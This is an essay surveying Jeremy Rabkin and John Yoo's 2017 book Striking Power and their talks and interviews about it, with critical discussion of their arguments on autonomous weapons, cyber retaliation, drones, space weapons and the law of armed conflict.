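# Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo's talks and interviews on Striking Power

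## The book, its authors and where they spoke

*Striking Power: How Cyber, Robots, and Space Weapons Change the Rules for War* is a book of about 300 pages by the American law professors Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo. Encounter Books, a conservative publisher in New York, released it on 12 September 2017. Over the following year Rabkin and Yoo promoted it, sometimes together but more often separately, at law schools and think tanks, on radio and podcasts, and at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

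Rabkin and Yoo argue that robots, cyber weapons and space weapons can make war less destructive, so the United States should embrace them. A weapon that hits one building, or shuts down one network for a week, kills fewer people than an invasion. A government with such weapons can put pressure on an opponent early and cheaply, warning it before many people have died. They think attempts to restrain the technology will probably fail in the long run, and may meanwhile hamper the response to terrorists, rogue states and the spread of nuclear weapons. They also argue that the rules of war should change to let states use the new weapons in this way, even against some civilian property.

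Rabkin and Yoo support this by pointing to the shrinking size of Western interventions. Some 600,000 American and allied troops drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and a little over a third of that number took Baghdad in 2003. An even smaller force, working with local fighters, removed the Taliban in 2001. In Libya in 2011 (the book gives 2010), the United States, Britain and France helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi without sending ground troops. Rabkin and Yoo grant that most of these interventions brought no permanent peace and that aircraft cannot hold territory. They present the new weapons as an alternative to either sending a large army or doing nothing. The examples fit the thesis only loosely, since piloted aircraft and soldiers did most of the fighting, and toppling a government is a different task from coercing one that stays in power. Kosovo, which they also mention, fits better,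 because NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 until its government gave way.

### The authors

Rabkin began as a political scientist, with a doctorate from Harvard. According to the Antonin Scalia Law School's profile *Jeremy Rabkin*, he spent more than two decades in Cornell University's Department of Government before joining George Mason University's law school in 2007. He taught international law and the law of armed conflict there and is now professor emeritus. His earlier books include *The Case for Sovereignty* and *Law Without Nations?*, which both defend national self-government against the claims of international bodies. President George W. Bush appointed him to the board of the US Institute of Peace and Barack Obama reappointed him, according to *Jeremy A. Rabkin*, a page from the National Security Institute, a centre at the same law school.

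Yoo came to the subject through government. He clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas and, according to his Hoover Institution biography, served as general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee under Orrin Hatch. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he worked on terrorism questions at the Justice Department, where he wrote what became known as the "torture memos". They argued that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods might be legal. KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, put the memos on the agenda alongside the new book, according to its summary of *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War* (2017). Yoo is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had already written on presidential war powers and, in *Point of Attack*, on preventive war.

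Rabkin and Yoo did not always agree about international law. In April 2012 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, held a roundtable on *Taming Globalization*, an earlier book that Yoo had written with another co-author. That co-author, who described the evening in Opinio Juris' *Taming Globalization Book Tour Hits DC* (2012), was mildly surprised that Rabkin criticised the book from the right. Three years later Rabkin and Yoo sat on the same panel about cyberwar, which the Federalist Society lists among Rabkin's contributions. Two of the other panellists, Stewart Baker and Eric Jensen, spoke alongside Rabkin again after *Striking Power* appeared.

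### The weapons and the law

In the book, "robots" means both autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a remotely piloted drone, a person at a distant console picks the target and fires, so a good record for these drones does not show that a machine would choose targets equally well. A cyber weapon is software that disrupts, damages or destroys an opponent's data, computers or the equipment those computers control. In his interview with Ben Weingarten (2017), *John Yoo on Killer Robots, Space Weapons, and The Future of Warfare*, Yoo gave the example of Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear plant and, he said, set the Iranian programme back by several years.

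International law has separate rules for starting a war and for fighting one, as the law professor Antonio Perez (2019) explains in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, a review essay on the book. The United Nations Charter governs the decision to use force. It generally forbids force between states but preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, regardless of who started the war.

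Yoo told Weingarten that necessity, distinction and proportionality are the core of the Western tradition of lawful fighting. Necessity allows only as much force as a legitimate military aim requires. Distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects but not on civilians and civilian objects, so a pilot may bomb a barracks but not the school across the street. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. For instance, a lorry full of ammunition is a lawful target, but if it is parked in a crowded market and a strike would probably kill fifty shoppers, the attacker must hold fire until the lorry reaches an empty road.

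Yoo defined proportionality more loosely, as using "a reasonable amount of force". This definition leaves out civilians and comes close to repeating necessity. An interview answer need not be as precise as a treaty, but the difference bears on his claim that the new weapons serve the old principles better.

The book would alter the rule of distinction more than any other. Vincent Vitkowsky, a New York lawyer who chaired the Federalist Society's practice group on international law, identified its most radical legal claim in a review, *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?* (2017). Rabkin and Yoo write that "we should prefer an attack on civilian infrastructure" to one on a military facility if it needs less force and puts fewer lives at risk. Current law already lets an attacker hit some infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share, such as a power station that supplies an air-defence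 radar. NATO struck power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers in the 1999 war, and its lawyers had to explain why these counted as military targets. Rabkin and Yoo would instead have governments admit that they hit civilian property to put pressure on an enemy. Their proposal does not extend to attacks on civilians themselves.

They would also loosen the law on starting a war. Vitkowsky reports that they object to reading the Charter as requiring a state to wait for an armed attack before it uses even limited force. Together, the two changes would let a government use force sooner and against a wider range of targets, on the understanding that it would use less of it.

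Much of Rabkin and Yoo's disagreement with other lawyers concerns Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions and spells out distinction and proportionality in detail. The United States has not ratified it, a refusal Yoo credited to President Reagan. Many international lawyers still regard its main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Rabkin and Yoo dispute that the targeting rules, taken as a whole, have that status.

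The protocol also restricts reprisals. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war committed to make an enemy stop its own violations. If one side wiped the records of the other's civilian banks, the victim might do the same until the attacks ended. Rabkin said in the Federalist Society's *Third Annual Mike Lewis Memorial Teleforum* (2018) that the United States had always meant to enforce the rules by threatening to retaliate in kind, and might well want to do so with cyber weapons.

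Rabkin was objecting to the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University who worked on both editions, explained its origin on the same call. In 2007, after Estonia moved a statue of a Russian soldier out of the centre of its capital, cyberattacks hit its government and financial institutions. A NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn then sponsored the study. The first edition, in 2013, dealt mainly with armed conflict, and the second, in 2017, added peacetime subjects such as sovereignty and human rights. The manual is not binding, even on NATO members. Rabkin complained that its drafters had taken Additional Protocol I as their baseline and that governments were beginning to treat the manual as more than scholars' opinion.

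### The appearances

Yoo did most of the publicity. He appeared ten times without Rabkin, if the Federalist Society's podcast page lists the speakers correctly, and Rabkin appeared twice without Yoo. They appeared together five times, including once at a book signing.

Yoo's first appearance was on the Federalist Radio Hour on publication day, and The Federalist (2017) printed a short summary. Two days later, he and the law professor Richard Epstein recorded an episode of their podcast, Law Talk (2017), before a Federalist Society audience in New York. They recorded another at Columbia Law School. Yoo was also a guest on The Ricochet Podcast's *When the Robots Rule* (2017) and on Fox News Radio, whose interview is on Audioboom as *Drones, Robotics & Modern Warfare* (2017). In San Francisco he talked with Quentin Hardy, head of editorial at Google Cloud, at the Commonwealth Club's *John Yoo: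 War with the Machines*. His last dated talk was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Center for Global Security Research's *How Cyber, Robots, and Space Weapons Change the Rules for War* (2018) includes the video and an abstract.

Rabkin's one solo interview about the book was with Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and Brian Egan. Baker (2017) called the book "delightfully iconoclastic" in his notes to *The Cyberlaw Podcast*.

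Rabkin and Yoo's joint appearances began with a launch at AEI and an episode of AEI's podcast, Banter, both described in an undated Ricochet notice. They then signed copies at the Federalist Society's annual convention in Washington on Thursday, 16 November 2017, a date worked out from the weekday in the society's notice, *NLC Book Signings*, and the convention dates on its *2017 National Lawyers Convention* page. In February 2018 they spoke at Rabkin's law school in the National Security Institute's *A Fireside Chat with Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo* (2018), moderated by Andrea Limbago, chief social scientist at the security company Endgame. The Federalist Society's student chapter at Northwestern University also lists both men for *Striking Power: How Modern Weaponry Changes the Rules of War*, without a date.

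| Date | Venue or programme | Who spoke | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2017 | Federalist Radio Hour | Yoo | Summary with two quotations (The Federalist) |
| 14 September 2017 | Law Talk, live in New York | Yoo, with Epstein | Recording and short notice (Law Talk) |
| 19 September 2017 (posted) | Law Talk, Columbia Law School | Yoo, with Epstein | Recording and short notice (Law Talk) |
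| 22 September 2017 | The Ricochet Podcast | Yoo | Recording and show notes (The Ricochet Podcast) |
| 26 September 2017 (posted) | The Cyberlaw Podcast | Rabkin | Recording and written notes (Baker) |
| 2 October 2017 | Commonwealth Club, San Francisco | Yoo | Announcement (Commonwealth Club) |
| 4 October 2017 | Fox News Radio | Yoo | Recording and short notice (Audioboom) |
| 15 November 2017 (published) | Close Encounters, Encounter Books | Yoo | Transcript and video (Weingarten) |
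| 16 November 2017 | Federalist Society convention, Washington | Both, signing books | Notice (Federalist Society) |
| 24 November 2017 | KQED Forum | Yoo | Summary (KQED) |
| 8 February 2018 | George Mason University | Both | Notice, summary and recording (National Security Institute) |
| 15 February 2018 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Yoo | Abstract and video (Center for Global Security Research) |
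| 6 September 2018 | Federalist Society teleforum on cyberwar | Rabkin, with Jensen | Transcript and recording (Federalist Society) |
| Undated | AEI book launch | Both | Video (Ricochet) |
| Undated | AEI's Banter podcast | Both | Recording and short notice (Ricochet) |
| Undated | Federalist Society, Northwestern University | Both listed | Event listing (Federalist Society) |
| Undated | Federalist Society podcast, *Striking Power* | Yoo (see below) | Recording and notice (Federalist Society) |

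Sources conflict over whether Rabkin took part in the last entry, the Federalist Society's *Striking Power* podcast. The society's page lists Vitkowsky as moderator of a discussion with "an author" of the book and credits only Yoo, while an aggregator's copy of the notice also names Rabkin. The society's list of Rabkin's contributions includes the book signing and the 2018 teleforum but not this podcast. Yoo probably spoke without Rabkin, and the aggregator may have taken Rabkin's name from the description of the book.

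Searches found no joint event at the Hoover Institution or the Heritage Foundation. The closest link to Hoover is Law Talk, since Yoo was once a visiting fellow at Hoover.

Only two of the seventeen appearances have a transcript, and neither records the two men together. Yoo's transcript, lightly edited for clarity, is of an interview for his publisher's series that he gave before President Trump refused to certify the Iran nuclear deal in October 2017. He discusses robots, space, cyber weapons, Iran and North Korea, and the interviewer is sympathetic throughout. Rabkin's is of a conference call on cyber operations and the law, held a year after publication, so it is weak evidence of how he would have defended autonomous weapons aloud.

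## The case they made in autumn 2017

Yoo began with the history of weapons, telling Weingarten that until recently technical progress had made war cheaper, more destructive and less discriminating. By his estimate, an AK-47 costs about ten dollars to make, and someone with almost no training can kill many people with it. States handed cheap weapons to huge conscript armies, and the two world wars killed millions. The AK-47 came after both wars, but the point holds for the rifles and machine guns of 1914 and 1939. Yoo thought the new weapons reverse the trend because highly trained people use them and they destroy little beyond the target.

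Yoo drew the book's two other claims from that reversal. The first is that governments gain options between inaction and invasion, and the second is that using those options early prevents larger wars.

### From mass production to precision

*Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (Rabkin and Yoo, 2017), an article adapted from the book, gives figures on the precision of drone strikes. By the estimates it uses, the United States launched 389 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. From 2006 on, the strikes killed 2,789 members of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and their allies, along with 158 civilians, or about one civilian in every nineteen dead. Rabkin and Yoo wrote that air forces in the Second World War or Vietnam would have dropped thousands of bombs to get the same result.

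That comparison makes drones look too good, because nobody in 2008 was proposing to carpet-bomb Pakistan's border regions. The realistic alternatives were a raid, an arrest or leaving the suspect alone. The count also depends on who was classified as a militant in places that few investigators could reach. These drones were also piloted remotely, so they weren't autonomous weapons.

Only eleven of the 389 drone strikes came before January 2008, after which the United States used drones far more often. Yoo complained to Weingarten that President Obama did not want to capture and interrogate terrorist leaders, so he had some 2,500 alleged terrorists killed instead and lost whatever they knew. Critics of drones similarly complained that a convenient weapon crowds out other ways of dealing with an enemy.

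Opponents of autonomous weapons had already used Yoo's example, the Kalashnikov, to argue the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), whose signatories included many AI and robotics researchers, predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. Some of Rabkin and Yoo's own points support this. They recommended drones partly because the Air Force could buy twenty Predators for the price of one F-35, expected robot tanks to cost far less than the M-1 Abrams, and pointed out that a small unmanned boat could quickly become a floating bomb. Weapons this cheap will not stay with highly trained Western forces for long. They may still be precise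 in American hands, but Yoo's contrast with the age of mass production holds only if they are also scarce.

### The self-driving car and the robot tank

Yoo's most concrete argument about autonomy was a comparison with Google's self-driving car. In New York, he said, the car has to handle tens of thousands of variables, including a grandmother crossing against the light, a poodle and a bicycle. He thought a tank with similar software would have an easier job. It would need to tell enemy soldiers from allied ones, read the terrain, shoot the enemy and avoid getting hit. In their article, Rabkin and Yoo likewise wrote that militaries "need only marry" the car's technology to the firing systems of drones.

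The figures they gave for the safety half of the comparison do not support it. They wrote that Google's system had driven more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year, with 32,000 deaths. That is one death per 94 million miles. An average human driver would almost certainly cover half a million miles without killing anyone, so Google's record could not show that its car was less deadly.

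The larger problem is that enemy soldiers try to keep a tank from detecting them, whereas pedestrians want cars to see them. Road authorities paint lanes and put up standard signs to make traffic predictable, but an enemy uses decoys, wears civilian clothes, parks next to ambulances and studies which shapes delay the software's response. In *Future of Warfare* (2015), his testimony to a Senate committee, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described military competition as a cycle of innovations, countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. A car can also brake when its software is unsure, but a tank that stops may be destroyed, and one that fires when unsure may kill civilians.

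Yoo's tank example also leaves out civilians, such as the grandmother who is still there when the fighting reaches her street, and enemies who are wounded or trying to surrender. The tank meets only enemy and allied soldiers. *Making the Case* (2016), published by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, argued that telling these groups apart means judging intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and posture, often while fighters are hiding who they are. Human Rights Watch doubted that software would ever do this reliably. Such doubts may date quickly, but better software would not end deception, because opponents adapt to it too.

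Perez thought the machines' reliability might be the book's weakest premise, and complained that Rabkin and Yoo treated theoretical possibilities as near certainties. Drawing on Scharre's later work, he pointed out that a machine's performance varies with the complexity of its surroundings. The comparison therefore remains somewhat persuasive at sea, where Yoo also expected robots to replace crews. A submarine hunting another in open water will meet few bystanders, though its opponent will still try to fool it.

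### Between inaction and invasion

In *We Must Think Anew*, the book's first chapter, Rabkin and Yoo argue more fully that limited force should prevent wars. They say wars often begin in miscalculation. Saddam Hussein seems to have assumed that nobody would seriously oppose his seizure of Kuwait, and Israel attacked its neighbours in 1967 partly because it did not trust its allies to protect it. Robotic and cyber weapons would let a government signal its resolve early, so the two sides could settle before the killing started.

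*No good options for responding to North Korean threat?*, a Fox News opinion piece from September 2017, made much the same case for the new weapons and cited a precedent, the "pacific reprisals" of the decades before the Second World War. A great power with a grievance would send a naval squadron to close a port or shell its harbour, without declaring war. A cyber attack on a banking system would be the modern version, and would work like a trade sanction, but faster.

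The chapter, at least in its opening pages on signals, does not address why drones and cyber weapons can make poor ones. Sending 10,000 soldiers shows that a government is ready to lose some of them, but sending a drone risks only a machine, so an opponent may conclude that the government will go no further. Cyber weapons make poor signals because a government that shows what it can break into prompts the other side to fix the vulnerability.

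Other critics worried about how often governments would use such weapons. Rabkin and Yoo quoted the security analyst Lawrence Korb, who feared that robots would make leaders think "warfare is easy", and P.W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, who expected more use of force as unmanned systems spread. They replied that a drone differs little from artillery or a ballistic missile, which also kill from a distance, and should be judged by whether it reduces harm to soldiers and civilians. That reply answers a complaint about the weapon's legality but doesn't address Korb and Singer's concern about the number of wars.

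An invented example shows why the number of campaigns matters. Suppose one large war kills 10,000 people and each precise strike campaign kills 500. Replacing the war with one campaign saves 9,500 lives. If a government fights ten campaigns because each kills relatively few people, the saving falls to 5,000, and at 20 campaigns it disappears.

More generally, let *L* be the deaths in the large war, *s* the deaths in each campaign and *p* the probability that the campaigns together prevent the war. A series of *n* campaigns saves lives only if

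*n* × *s* < *p* × *L*

If the chance of preventing the war is even, the limit drops from 20 campaigns to 10. The limit is also 10 if prevention is certain but one campaign in twenty sets off a different war of the same size, because each campaign then causes 1,000 deaths on average (500, plus a twentieth of 10,000).

Yoo wanted *n* to rise. He told Weingarten that the real danger was that the United States and its allies would use force "too little", not Western adventurism. His answer to the arithmetic would be that the alternative to early action is seldom peace. If left alone, Iran or North Korea would acquire a nuclear arsenal, and the war that followed would be much worse than the one a government had declined to risk. This is a serious reply, because if the prevented war would have killed 200,000 people, the limit in the simple case is 400 campaigns. But it depends on *p* and *L*, which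 we can't infer from a missile's accuracy. Yoo himself twice said "hopefully" when he described earlier intervention and its results.

Yoo's historical examples are mixed. In the 2017 Los Angeles Times op-ed *No one wants an arms race*, he listed limited attacks that other states had tolerated despite the UN Charter: Reagan's bombing of Libya, Israel's destruction of Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and Clinton's cruise missile strikes on Iraq. He was making a legal argument, but the list is also a fair test of whether such attacks prevent later wars. The United States later went to war with the governments of both Iraq and Libya. Syria supports him better, since it had no reactor when civil war broke out. He also blamed the rise of the Islamic State on America's "walking away from Iraq". If he was right, the remedy was to keep soldiers there, a burden the new weapons were supposed to lift.

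### North Korea

Yoo developed the argument most fully for North Korea, which had tested long-range missiles and what appeared to be a hydrogen bomb that summer. He thought the United States had two bad options. It could let Kim Jong Un keep missiles able to reach America, or it could destroy them in a conventional war. He thought the war would succeed, but that North Korean artillery could cause a million civilian casualties in Seoul.

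Yoo's first alternative was a layered missile defence. Drones around North Korea would shoot at missiles in the boost phase, just after launch, when a missile is slow and its hot exhaust makes it easy to see. Upgraded and more automated Aegis cruisers, the Navy's anti-missile ships, would form a second layer, and weapons in orbit a third. Yoo said that the existing interceptors in Alaska and California try to hit warheads on their way down, when they are hardest to hit. The interceptors actually aim at warheads still in space, which is also difficult. He agreed with Weingarten that their success rate was poor. He did not think a shield had to be perfect, because one that works some of the time still changes an attacker's calculation.

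The boost phase lasts only a few minutes, so a drone would have to wait close by, within reach of North Korean air defences. In a longer version of the plan, published in The Hill as *Space weapons, robotics and cyber are key to defeating North Korea*, Yoo also suggested that drones could patrol North Korean airspace and destroy nuclear arsenals, research sites and missile bases. That would turn a missile defence plan into a first strike on a nuclear state. North Korea's guns would still be aimed at Seoul, and Kim could retaliate just as heavily against a more accurate attack.

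The second instrument was financial pressure. Yoo asked why the United States should not freeze or transfer out the assets that North Korean leaders keep in foreign banks. He also proposed hacking into and taking down companies that trade with North Korea, including Chinese ones, until the country was under "a full economic and internet blockade". He acknowledged that these measures would not shoot down a missile, but they would make the arsenal more expensive to keep.

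Such an operation is attractive because nobody need die in it. But the banks and companies are in other countries, most importantly China, which has nuclear weapons. Yoo hoped that China would restrain North Korea to keep the United States from building up missile defences, which could also blunt China's own small arsenal. China might do that, but it might equally treat the sabotage of its companies as an attack and retaliate. There is also a tension in Yoo's picture of Kim. He called Kim "a pretty unstable person" in the interview and a "madman" in the op-ed, but economic pressure works on a ruler who weighs consequences, and such a ruler can probably also be deterred by the nuclear weapons the United States already has.

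### Cyber retaliation

Yoo argued that China and Russia were already waging a low-intensity cyber war on the United States. China had stolen the government's personnel database, and Russia had tried to influence the 2016 election. In his account, the Obama administration held back its own cyber weapons in the hope of reaching an understanding with both countries, and they took advantage. Because cyber attacks were cheaper than defence and he did not trust either government to keep a bargain, he wanted the United States to retaliate until the attacks stopped. He thought people exaggerated the danger of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the country's networks, because America had the best hackers and lacked only the will to use them.

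Yoo's example of a cyber weapon was Stuxnet, which supports only part of this argument. Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges without an air raid. That is good evidence that software can replace bombs in sabotage, but not that it can deter, meaning persuade an opponent not to act. Yoo himself still expected Iran to have a nuclear weapon within ten years. He did not offer a case in which one state answered a hack in kind and the hacking then declined, which would be a better test. If attack really is cheap for everyone, retaliation may also start an exchange in which the country with more of its economy online has more to lose.

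Rabkin had argued for retaliation well before the book. He and Ariel Rabkin wrote an essay for the Hoover Institution, *To Confront Cyber Threats*. According to Hoover's summary, they wanted the United States to repudiate some of the limits that lawyers had carried over from conventional war, and to deter cyber attacks by threatening to answer in kind. They found better guidance in the older international law that the American founders knew. At an April 2013 briefing, Rabkin (2013) replied "if only" when another speaker said that the Obama administration was reduced to threatening retaliation.

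Rabkin took up the related subject of "hacking back", where the victim of an intrusion breaks into the intruder's machines, on the Cyberlaw Podcast in September 2017. In the news portion, he and Baker discussed what advocates of the practice could learn from the CCleaner attack, in which hackers had hidden malicious code in a popular program for tidying up computers. Baker's notes don't record Rabkin's conclusions, but in *Hacking Back Without Cracking Up*, he and Ariel Rabkin proposed that the government license security firms to hack back for private clients, who would pay for the work and bear the risk. Yoo spoke of retaliation by the government, but under this scheme private firms would carry out part of it.

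### The ban and the protocol

In August 2017, three weeks before the book came out, 116 founders and heads of technology companies sent the United Nations a letter about autonomous weapons. Yoo told Weingarten that they wanted a ban. As Fortune (2017) reported, the demand for a ban was in the press release, and the letter was more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all". The researchers' letter of 2015 had explicitly called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

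Yoo could not see the objection. He said these were weapons like any others, and that the moral question is why someone uses a weapon, not what kind it is. If anything, he thought they were more moral, because they reduced killing. He suspected that the signatories really objected to war itself, and he did not think they were qualified to judge how to reduce it. He had a point about the causes of war, on which roboticists have no special authority. But his case also depends on whether the machines will work as intended, and the 2017 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, who are among the world's best-known AI researchers.

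In their joint article, Rabkin and Yoo added that autonomous killing was nothing new, since a land mine explodes when someone comes near and a cruise missile follows a programmed path. The land mine example weakens their case, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines because they cannot tell a soldier from a child. The 2015 letter expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

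Human Rights Watch used the same distinction in its most effective reply. Weapons that leave the decision to fire with a person can already track targets precisely and keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomous weapons would give up little of either benefit. The drone figures from Pakistan support this reply, because the ban would not cover those drones. Supporters of autonomy answered that in some fights, events will move too fast for people or the radio link to the operator will be cut. Human Rights Watch said that simpler automatic systems, which run through a fixed sequence in a predictable setting, could handle missile defence; if so, Yoo could keep much of his missile shield under a ban.

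Rabkin and Yoo had a stronger argument about enforcement. In the Los Angeles Times, Yoo predicted that rivals would sign a treaty only as a ruse and that inspectors would probably miss secret robotics programmes. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update may turn the first into the second. Human Rights Watch relied instead on stigma, which it expected to make even many states outside the treaty comply. Its precedent was blinding lasers, which governments banned before any army had adopted them. But a blinding laser is easier to give up than a technology with as many military uses as autonomy. Yoo instead cited the crossbow, which the Catholic Church tried and failed to ban.

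Yoo rejected Additional Protocol I as the product of a "pro-Third World, pro-guerrilla, pro-terrorist movement" that wanted to deprive the West of its technological advantage. He said Reagan refused to ratify it because it would have given guerrillas and terrorists the same protection as soldiers who follow the rules, and that even the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* praised the refusal. Yoo preferred a few old principles to a long code, and saw no reason for the United States to restrain itself against enemies who win by cheating.

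Reagan's objection, as Yoo reported it, was about who counts as a lawful fighter. It does not apply to the protocol's articles on distinction and proportionality, two of the principles Yoo wanted to keep, or to Article 36, which deals most directly with new weapons. Article 36 requires a state to check whether a weapon it is developing or buying would be unlawful to use. Human Rights Watch reported that fewer than 30 states were known to carry out such reviews, and that in 2016 the United States, though not a party to the treaty, had proposed a non-binding document on how to conduct them.

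## Questions from audiences and reviewers, 2017 to 2018

Yoo's rejection of Additional Protocol I matters most in practice for whether a government may attack civilian infrastructure. KQED's Forum programme had this question on its agenda in November 2017, along with Yoo's memos on interrogation. On both subjects, Yoo would allow the government to do more than most international lawyers would. KQED's summary doesn't include any questions from listeners.

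The notices for the other live events don't report any questions. These are Ricochet's notice of the AEI launch, the National Security Institute's notice of the George Mason chat, and Law Talk's notice of its New York recording, which advertised a question session afterward. In an undated notice about the book, the Berkeley Technology Law Journal asked how the new weapons change the costs and benefits of military intervention, and answered with Yoo's usual claim that they can do less harm.

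Weingarten asked what Yoo would do about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Yoo had opposed the deal because it gave Iran its benefits at the start, but he understood why some people would now keep it. He would break it if it kept the United States from taking military or cyber measures or from building a missile defence in space, even though the deal was meant to make the new weapons unnecessary.

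### Attacks on civilian property

Vitkowsky liked the book but asked the hardest questions about it. He reviewed it twice and moderated the Federalist Society's podcast about it. An editor's note to his second review, the society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, describes the review as favourable. He left others to dispute Rabkin and Yoo's legal history and concentrated on the effects of the attacks they proposed.

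Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Everything else is a civilian object, which an attacker may not target, even in reprisal. A factory that makes tank engines is a military objective under this test, but a chain of supermarkets is not, even if closing the shops would turn the public against the war.

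Rabkin and Yoo would let a government shut down the supermarkets' payment system, provided the force was non-lethal. They would also change the proportionality test. According to Vitkowsky's account for the Federalist Society, they would ask only whether the harm to civilians significantly outweighs the benefit of ending the conflict sooner and with less destruction.

The present test weighs civilian harm against the military advantage of the attack itself. An air force can estimate the advantage of destroying a radar because it knows which of its aircraft the radar threatens. Nobody can estimate as confidently by how many days a blackout would shorten a war. Ending a war is also such a large benefit that an optimistic government could use it to justify almost any loss of property. Vitkowsky wrote that the proposal is "anathema" to specialists, and they have good reason to resist a rule that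 depends on a political forecast rather than on what an object is used for, which intelligence officers can often find out.

Rabkin and Yoo replied that governments already pressure civilians through embargoes and sanctions, which the UN Charter allows the Security Council to impose. The comparison is fair, since a long embargo can hurt people more than a week without credit cards. They also quoted the Union general Philip Sheridan, who thought that reducing people to poverty brought "prayers for peace" sooner than killing them. His campaign is weaker support because he burned barns and crops during a war that was also killing hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so it cannot show that property damage alone would have been enough.

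Rabkin had given a fuller defence before the book, in *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, written with Ariel Rabkin. They traced the protection of civilian property to land warfare, where an invading army promised to leave civilians alone if they stayed out of the fighting. Navies made no such promise. A warship would stop a merchant ship, check its nationality and, if it was an enemy's, take the ship and cargo as a prize but spare the crew. They thought cyber conflict was closer to this older naval warfare, because an attacker can cause economic loss without endangering anyone's life. In his 2013 remarks, Rabkin added that the US Navy still plans for blockades, which put pressure on an enemy's whole economy.

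The analogy depends on that nationality check. Rabkin and his co-author acknowledged that the old system broke down in the twentieth century partly because submarines and aircraft could not board a ship before sinking it. Malware that spreads by itself has the same defect. Vitkowsky listed Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya among programs that had spread from computer to computer across regions or around the world. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals in May 2017.

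Rabkin and Rabkin had a better argument for leaving military networks alone. A mid-level officer who loses contact with his superiors during a crisis may overreact, and commanders who fear losing control of their nuclear weapons may use them first. An attack on a bank is less likely to cause that kind of panic. But a government could respond by sparing both the bank and the military network.

### How much harm is an inconvenience?

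Rabkin and Yoo gave the example of cutting off a city's electricity, which they said would cause "inconvenience" to many civilians. Vitkowsky thought it would almost inevitably kill some of them. Drivers would crash at dark traffic lights, ambulances would arrive too late, and hospital patients would be at risk. While he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care before Hurricane Harvey because they feared a power failure would stop the infants' respirators. He added that losing air conditioning could kill people in hot weather, and that food shortages could lead to riots.

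The effect of a blackout depends largely on how long it lasts. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and the operators restored it within hours. There were no known deaths, so "inconvenience" is a reasonable word for it. But the blackout also put no visible pressure on the Ukrainian government. Rabkin and Yoo need an outage that coerces without doing harm, but one short enough to be harmless may be too short to coerce anyone.

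Vitkowsky also thought they had paid too little attention to financial damage. He expected an attack that brought down a stock exchange to cause chaos, perhaps as widespread and disruptive as the conventional bombing of a city. The Tallinn Manual records disagreement over whether such an attack would count as an armed attack, because some experts doubted that financial loss alone was damage in the legal sense. Rabkin and Yoo can fairly take this as evidence that the law was unsettled, but not that the harm would be small.

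His broadest doubt was whether accurate weapons would make politics predictable. He granted that the new weapons would be more precise than older ones, but he thought a government that meant an attack as a restrained signal might still find itself in a full-scale war. He added that other countries would have these weapons too, and that one with a weak army and good programmers might become more willing to attack, which would make the world less stable.

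Rabkin and Yoo dismissed fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" partly because Stuxnet had reportedly taken four or five years and billions of dollars to develop. Yet Yoo told Weingarten that attack is "very cheap" in cyber conflict. Both statements can be true, since a crude attack costs little and a precise one costs a lot. But the case for cyber weapons as a humane alternative depends on precise attacks, and governments that are in a hurry or lack America's budget will be tempted to use crude ones.

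Rabkin and Yoo accepted more restraint in space than Yoo's dismissal of arms control would suggest. They wanted governments to limit their use of anti-satellite weapons voluntarily, because nuclear powers rely on satellites for early warning of an attack. They also favoured a narrow international ban on space weapons designed to hit targets on the ground, because such weapons would upset the balance of power. One proposed weapon is a tungsten rod, twenty feet long and a foot across, that would fall from orbit at 36,000 feet per second. By those figures it would release about as much energy as 120 tonnes of TNT, far less than a nuclear bomb but concentrated on one spot. Opponents of autonomous weapons had made a similar argument about the balance of power, so Rabkin and Yoo needed to explain why it justified a treaty on space weapons but not on autonomous ones.

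### Rabkin and Jensen on the Tallinn Manual

The fullest record of Rabkin answering questions is the Federalist Society's teleforum of 6 September 2018. The discussion was about cyberwar, and nobody mentioned *Striking Power*. The society holds the call each year in memory of Mike Lewis, a naval aviator who became a law professor. Eric Kadel, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, moderated and asked nearly all the questions.

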